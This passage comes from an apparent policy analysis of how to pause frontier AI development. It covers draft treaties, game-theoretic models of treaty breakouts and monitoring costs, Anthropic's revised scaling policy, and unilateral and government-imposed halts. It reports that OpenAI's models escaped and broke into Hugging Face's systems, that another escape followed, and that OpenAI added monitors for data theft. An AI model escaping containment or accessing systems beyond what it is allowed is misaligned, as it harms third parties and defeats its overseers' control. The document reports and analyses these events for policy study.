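Governments could build enforcement into the hardware instead. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would punish a great power without a missile strike. But governments would have to build and accept the equipment before it was needed, and the draft leaves it as an option.

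Without such equipment, a government that caught the other cheating could still resume its own AI development. That would end the pause, but the cheating government would no longer be developing AI without competition.

### Countries that stay out

A treaty between the United States and China alone would not hold for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

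The draft's main incentive for joining is access to AI chips. Chip sales would normally be approved between members but not to outsiders. This could work because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though members could end that too.

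Taiwan would be awkward to include in a treaty because China doesn't accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United States.

The coalition could do less about models a holdout already has. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would limit further training of these models, but a holdout would not have agreed to that limit. Because Washington and Beijing would be on the same side, they could threaten a holdout with sanctions or sabotage more credibly than they can threaten each other.

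### How earlier treaties ended

Treaties on dangerous technology usually explain how one country may leave, but not how to tell when the danger has passed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | After a minimum term, one member's notice ended the treaty two years later | Several members broke its letter or spirit, and Japan gave notice |
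| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | "Extraordinary events" | North Korea left in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | "Extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | "Extraordinary events", with three months' notice | Nobody left, but President Yeltsin admitted a violation by Moscow |
| START (1991) | 15-year term, or "extraordinary events" with six months' notice | The Soviet Union collapsed first; Russia suspended its part in a successor, New START, which has since expired |
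| Montreal Protocol (1987) | After four years, with one year's notice | Nobody left |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | After three years, with one year's notice | The United States has given notice twice |

Several of these treaties required great powers to give up weapons they already had. The Washington treaty made navies scrap dozens of capital ships, and START required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. So there is precedent for a training limit set below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues rightly add that a precedent shows that governments can accept a measure, but not whether it will work for AI.

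A treaty may not hold if a great power changes its mind. The United States left the missile-defence treaty because it prevented the country from building defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. In 2019 it also left a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. A government could likewise leave an AI pause if it came to see AI as the answer to a new threat.

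Membership is also weak evidence of compliance. By September 2025, only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had filed the climate plans due that February. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its members stayed in and attended meetings but neglected the limits.

The ozone treaties are the most encouraging case. Governments first signed the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to research, and agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss did, Finke would put the limits first and have the parties use the time to work out when to lift them. Speed is also a problem for inspection. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic noted in its June essay that the inspection system for intermediate-range missiles took decades to build, and concluded that "We don't have that long."

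### Notice, and the end of the pause

Scher and colleagues ask a departing country for twelve months' notice, and Finke recommends four. They have different dangers in mind.

Scher and colleagues worry that a country might leave the treaty, so they would require it to spend the withdrawal year handing over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or destroying them under supervision. Other members could still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence. These terms go further than any withdrawal clause they found in earlier treaties. But a government that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason not to comply, and North Korea has shown that a determined state can leave a treaty and endure the sanctions.

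Finke recommends letting members withdraw from the treaty with about four months' notice. A country that never signed could obtain enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them, and members would need to be free to respond before it opened. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

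Scher and colleagues set no date for ending the pause for everyone. They suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse, and a single project under global monitoring is ready to proceed carefully. These conditions address the danger directly, but reasonable governments could disagree for years about whether they had been met.

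Finke examined simpler tests and found problems with each. Several years without AI accidents would show little about more powerful models, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the governments it advised. A technical test, such as paying people to try to make a model produce harmful output, can make the model seem safer than it is. In one such exercise, no tester broke all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours, but several people did so within five days of the developer opening the challenge to the public.

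Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats. But companies that expected the treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

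The two plans also differ in what one government can do by refusing to agree. The United States or China could keep the limits in force under the Scher draft by refusing to change them, but could apparently end them under Finke's plan by refusing to agree to anything.

### How quickly a follower catches up

If the main punishment for cheating is that the victim resumes racing, the victim has to discover the breakout and restart before it falls behind. Gan calls the time available for this the "response window" and models how it changes during a pause.

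In the model, the country that is behind (the follower) advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them. If own research goes at a constant speed, a follower catches a leader that has stopped after

ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader stops.

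If a follower has been keeping pace six months behind, with diffusion contributing 3.9 times as much as its own research, then δ is about 13%, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. Its speed falls to about 60% of the original when half the gap is gone, and to about 20% just before it catches up.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would explain both. In the full model, where research also speeds up as AI and compute improve, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share no one has measured directly.

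This delay lets the leading country stop alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. If both countries race, the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and does safety research, the chance is 29%, slightly higher than the 27% if both stop for that long. But these figures assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other. If the follower finishes its project regardless, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

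A leader that slows down without stopping has to keep about 0.85% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead. If it caps its own monthly risk, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the cap takes effect late, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. If better security halves diffusion, the leader gains almost three more months before the follower catches up.

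### Why the agreement has a clock

A joint pause can last longer than 12 months. If both countries pause for 36 months and spend that time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls to 2.3%. The difficulty is that their stock of chips keeps growing.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during the pause, as companies buy chips to serve customers. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it. It would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it cheated from the start, but only 5.74 months if it began two years into the pause.

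Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a breakout that the other side answers too late. If cheating is caught in time, the result is a race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

Monitoring has to reach that 32% within the response window, so a shorter window requires inspectors to search harder each month. An agreement is possible as long as, for each country, the burden of deterring a breakout is no greater than the gain from a pause instead of a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5.

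| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would think deterrence was worth the money.

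With only a 32% chance of detection, about two breakouts in three would succeed, and the agreement holds only because governments in the model care about average payoffs. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a breakout at the start would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

Gan tests how far the date moves when the terms or the rivals change.

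| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
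| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which makes keeping it more valuable and cheating less tempting. The figure for cheaper monitoring is based on a planned 36-month pause. Gan's game ends at month 31.8 because after that a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

Evenly matched countries have the least time to detect a violation. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a rival can't begin at the original cost of monitoring, but it can if monitoring costs half as much. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China if China closes the gap in chips.

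### How much to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges having no evidence for setting the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. The example also assumes that a government can restart its programme instantly and that the leader would need a fixed 12 months to achieve a decisive breakout. If that time shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4. The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast for any real treaty.

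Two of the assumptions are especially important. The first is that a country suffers a decisive loss as soon as its rival passes it. In the example, a cheating follower overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. So the breakout is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

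In an assurance game, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, Gan's requirement for deterrence would not apply, but each country would still need enough monitoring to be confident that the other was complying.

Greater danger doesn't always make agreement easier. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with the main scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout by restarting, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. With a much lower risk, the benefit of a pause is too small to justify it, and the agreement fails almost at once.

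The direction of the result is more certain than the dates. As long as compute grows and AI does not advance, a late breakout will be faster than an early one. This makes one of the less prominent clauses in the Scher draft look important. It lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If the limit only allowed owners to replace old chips, the time needed for a breakout would shrink more slowly or stop shrinking. That would hurt chip makers and their customers, as well as anyone hoping to use existing AI more widely during the pause.

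### Plan A's five years

The best-known proposal for a long pause needs much more time than Gan's example allows. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each declares its compute, allows training only in audited clusters, and keeps research open to view.

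Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two governments regulate frontier AI together, so neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, Rodriguez and Cox explain that the extra decade is for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping decisions reversible. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. People who want faster AI development have dismissed the plan as doom-mongering.

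Five years is 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example and more than twice the 25.5 months with matched safety research. Planning a longer pause doesn't help by itself. In a variant with slower AI progress and a planned pause of 72 months, the pause could hold until month 19.1 at the latest, or month 27.8 with matched safety research.

The comparison is rough, because the pauses begin at different points. Gan's example stops AI when it can automate AI engineering, while Plan A lets it reach the level of top experts first. Plan A also leaves six years between the agreement and the pause to build inspection systems, which could make monitoring much cheaper than Gan assumes.

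According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries. That guards against one company or government controlling superintelligence, but it would also make rivals more evenly matched, which might leave them less time to respond to a breakout, as it does in Gan's model. Plan A would need cheap and very fast detection to combine an even balance of power with a five-year pause. A cap on chip production would also help.

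### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Experts told Lim and Kok that the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

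At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The governments set the next exchange for November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

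A hotline could be useful during a pause. If an AI system escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But a government secretly training a forbidden model would be unlikely to report itself over the hotline.

Scher and colleagues imagine governments reaching the proposed treaty in stages, and the September agreement resembles a small part of the early stages. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two leaders and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The governments test inspection methods and negotiate limits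 on training only in the third stage.

China's position on such limits is unclear. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, and contrasted this with Trump's habit of dismissing fears about AI. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June, thought China was unlikely to join a pause. He thought it had shown some interest in safeguards, but mostly as a way to reduce the American lead. That lead comes mainly from access to chips, which China is determined to match.

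Even if Goldstein is right about China's motives, those motives could give it a reason to sign. Under the Scher draft, Beijing would get two things it wants: the United States would give up its lead, and American companies could normally sell chips to China, as members could to one another. Washington would have to decide whether a verified pause was worth these concessions, and in September it kept chip exports out of the talks.

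## One company or one country acting alone

The United States and China have agreed only to keep talking, and American developers that agree among themselves to pause risk an antitrust case. Anyone who wants AI to slow down before that changes has to act alone. A company can hold back its own models whatever its rivals do, or it can promise to hold back if they do too, in which case it gives up nothing until they do. A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, which solves the coordination problem between companies in that country but not between countries.

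Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped or delayed parts of their work for weeks at a time, and the US government has blocked releases. But no frontier developer has stopped for long enough to lose its competitive position, and no government has ordered one to stop training.

### The promise Anthropic made and withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for its own models. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it promised to pause training, whatever its rivals did.

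Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left levels 4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic instead rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the old rules had partly worked, since they had pushed the company to build its level 3 safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, yet passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished.

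The higher levels also looked unachievable for one company. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard that would protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, and calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would help by this stage, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

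That admission makes the change hard to defend as a response to events. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had become difficult to keep, because of an argument it could just as well have made in 2023. Ambiguous tests are a better reason to redesign the trigger than to make a pause depend on rivals, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could still wait until it can. The security argument is stronger. If no company can meet a standard alone, a promise to stop until it does is a promise to stop indefinitely, and Anthropic may have been right that it would not have kept such a promise.

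### What the policy requires now

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to show that even a hostile state, or the developer's own chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plans are to do ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review.

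An appendix lists the promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, clearly has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
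| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that people who want a pause worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that situation, Anthropic has no duty to delay anything. The first promise also expires as rivals catch up, and delaying helps them do so.

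In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it saw fit, and the appendix adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Because neither statement is a commitment, rivals and the public can't hold the company to pausing.

Both promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if automated research seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a demanding test, because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra compute and better algorithms, a year at double pace brings an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that it wouldn't count the threshold as met if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

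Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Even so, neither promise to delay seems to apply. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, and showing that every close rival has strong safeguards would be at least as hard.

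### OpenAI's two-week halt

OpenAI had made no comparable promise to stop after an accident, but it did stop some of its work after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then cleared the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

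On 7 August OpenAI gained a second reason to worry when it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House. When OpenAI described all this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems.

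Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the halt covered only some aspects of training, and OpenAI continued smaller runs to check how its models behaved. The company used the time to expand its monitoring. Before the break-in, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated investigators look for warning signs such as data theft, and if staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

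OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Other developers and regulators now have a rough figure for how much compute the safeguard requires, which a theoretical study would not have given them. The new safeguards did not prevent another escape, though, and OpenAI halted training again in late September.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security work was not good enough by then. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general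 release of new advanced models.

The most novel step is a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The company can presumably keep using older models for this research, so the rule only delays the speedup from the new model.

Amodei thinks 14 days is too short. In the same essay, he recommends that the law set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it. Reuters attributed the difference between the two waits to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may extend it.

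In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates how much time the waits could gain. If it takes six more generations of models before people can no longer stop the process, and all progress ceases during each 14-day wait, the total gain is 84 days. The longer wait, of 60 to 90 days per generation, would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström considers even that a poor substitute for stopping. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the destruction, whatever its competitors do.

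The six-week delay may matter more than the waiting period because it has a condition attached. If the safeguards are still inadequate in January, outsiders will see whether Anthropic postpones the run again.

### Why a company might go first

In the autumn, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among AI researchers, named the more radical position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect the race to continue, their employees should quit, and countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home. Alexander opposes all of this. Mowshowitz holds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, though he doesn't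 think every company must stop at once.

Acting alone has considerable practical advantages. A company can begin the same day, as OpenAI did. It needs no antitrust waiver, treaty or inspectors. It can also define the halt to suit its own teams, which avoids a long argument over what counts as "frontier" or "similar".

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version of the unilateral pause that is easier for a company to accept. One developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody follows, it resumes.

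This differs from Anthropic's conditional offer in that the company stops first, so it only has to judge when to give up. A company that promises to stop once others stop has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they really have, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

In the earlier two-developer example, with a catastrophe cost of 1,000, each developer expects −76 while both race. If one publicly halts and the other follows, both get 40, a gain of 116 for the company that went first. If the other never follows and the first stays stopped, the first gets −100, a loss of 24. Going first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being followed is above 24/140, or about 17%. If the first company resumes racing after losing only a tenth of those 24 points, the chance needs to be only about 2%.

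Whether a rival would follow depends on the game. At a cost of 1,000, a rival that believes the halt is real does better by joining it, getting 40 instead of −10. At a cost of 300, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the rival races on because that gets it 60 instead of 40. A short halt therefore gives up fairly little and can show which game the rivals think they are in, but only if they can see it while it is happening and have time to respond. OpenAI's two-week pause did not meet these conditions, because the company described it afterwards. If there are several rivals, one that keeps racing may be enough to spoil the result.

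### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company that adopts good practices can make others copy them through ordinary competition, which he calls a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

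Amodei wants Anthropic at the front because a leading company has more influence on the others, though he concedes that being there also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one to better safeguards and one to superintelligence. That is a bad approach if even the best available safeguards are inadequate. The case for leading is weaker still because Amodei accepts in a footnote that the method also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could then slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence over safety practices.

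### Who takes the lead

The main argument against stopping alone is that someone else would take the lead. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, an economics blog post sponsored by an AI company, that precautions such as extra monitoring or a delayed release are expensive, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and competition would push everyone towards riskier choices.

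Alexander's reasoning is similar. He prefers a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In case it doesn't, he wants careful companies to build up a lead, stop when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe before other companies catch up.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies that this plan looks the same as racing until the last moment. If everybody follows the same rule, he argues, each company will believe it is the responsible one and speed up to stay ahead of the others. He compares this to a holy war, where both sides are sure they are right.

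A more practical difficulty is that the plan needs a company to recognise the critical moment and stop there, which Anthropic's experience suggests is hard. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise partly because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed thresholds it had written itself. Companies will be under more pressure to interpret the evidence in their own favour when the commercial reward is closer.

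How much a company loses by stopping depends on how far behind its rivals are. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, so a six-week delay helps Chinese developers very little. But Anthropic has hardly any lead over OpenAI, and a halt of a few months could put it in second place. Whether that would make the world less safe depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than OpenAI, which is hard for outsiders to check.

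### What rivals actually did

Four episodes give some evidence about whether rivals follow.

| Step taken alone | Effect on the company's speed | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | Small, as its safeguards proved affordable | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months |
| OpenAI's halt, July and August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, and longer for the largest run | Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause |
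| Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Small | OpenAI made the same commitment, and a White House accord recommended similar steps |
| Anthropic's waiting period and delays, November 2026 | At least six weeks on the next model | Too recent to judge |

Rivals copied the steps that did little to slow anyone down, but none stopped training when OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that companies were limiting or slowing some releases but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "stopping". Anthropic's answer was reasonable if its safeguards were better, but less than a month later Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

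The record doesn't confirm the fear of losing the lead either. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the strongest public models, so a few weeks of caution did not make it fall behind. The halts so far have been too short to show what would happen after six months.

Four cases are also too few to isolate the effect of setting an example. In 2023 the British government was asking developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit, so the first row can't be credited to Anthropic's example alone. Still, anyone counting on imitation to bring about a pause has to explain why rivals would copy a measure they have so far declined to copy.

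### How one government reaches foreign companies

A government can stop the companies on its territory from racing each other, without any antitrust problem. It can also influence companies elsewhere if they want its customers or need technology that it controls.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it can stop | What continues abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Sale of the model in the EU | Training, and sale everywhere else |
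| US controls on chip exports | Foreign buyers of advanced chips | Many legal purchases of new chips | Work on chips already delivered, smuggled or made locally |
| US order of June 2026 | An American developer and its foreign users | Access to particular models | Foreign developers' models |
| California and New York laws | Large developers doing business there | Secrecy about safety plans and serious incidents | Nearly everything |

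The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so its leverage over AI companies comes from the value of its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, including companies based in San Francisco or Hangzhou. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate such models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

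A developer that found the rules too burdensome could leave the European market. If Europe brought in a fifth of its revenue, a company that expected to win a race for superintelligence might accept the loss. More often, it will probably be cheaper for a developer to meet the European rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model. But the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe while its developer went on using it internally to build the next one.

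The United States can also slow developers in other countries by restricting their access to chips. Its export rules cover many chips made abroad, because the factories use American tools and software, so it can stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling to a Chinese developer. This slows Chinese developers without their consent and gives American developers more time to slow down themselves. For that reason, Amodei wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it seeks talks with China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills in Congress, called Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

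The controls have limits that grow with time. They don't remove chips that Chinese companies already have, they encourage China to make its own, and they matter less as algorithms improve. A government that refuses to sell chips also has less to offer when it asks for a joint pause.

The US government has also applied export controls to models themselves. Export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An executive order issued in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

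The order shows how fast a government can act when it doesn't need anyone's agreement. Within days, and without a new statute, it stopped access to two finished models, which no voluntary policy had done. But the halt lasted 19 days and didn't restrict Anthropic's training. Foreign customers who lost access could turn to Chinese models. Because officials use this power case by case, developers also have little idea what would trigger it next, so it is a poor guide to how carefully they should train.

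American states have chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of these must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All of them must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets the state halt a training run.

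SB 53 makes a voluntary plan enforceable, but a company that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with such laws, so breaking a promise in the policy may not break the law. The law's threshold of 10^26 training operations is also becoming outdated. According to Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

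Congress could override the state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees, at least for frontier models. When state laws differ, developers also have a reason to move to places with weaker rules, though a state as large as California is hard to avoid altogether.

The most drastic option would be for the US government to halt frontier training at every American developer. This would end the close race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which no single company can do, and inspectors could check compliance within the United States. Chinese developers could continue, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest is only about six months behind. Tighter chip controls and better protection against theft could extend the American lead. Once that lead ran out, the government would have to let its companies resume or accept that the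 most capable AI was being built under another country's rules.

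## How liability would change a developer's choices without an agreement

A government unwilling to order its developers to stop could instead make them pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects a large bill has a reason to hold back even if nobody else does. This threat is fairly weak under existing American law, because victims would often struggle to prove their case, and the worst disasters would leave nobody alive to sue or far too little money to compensate those who did.

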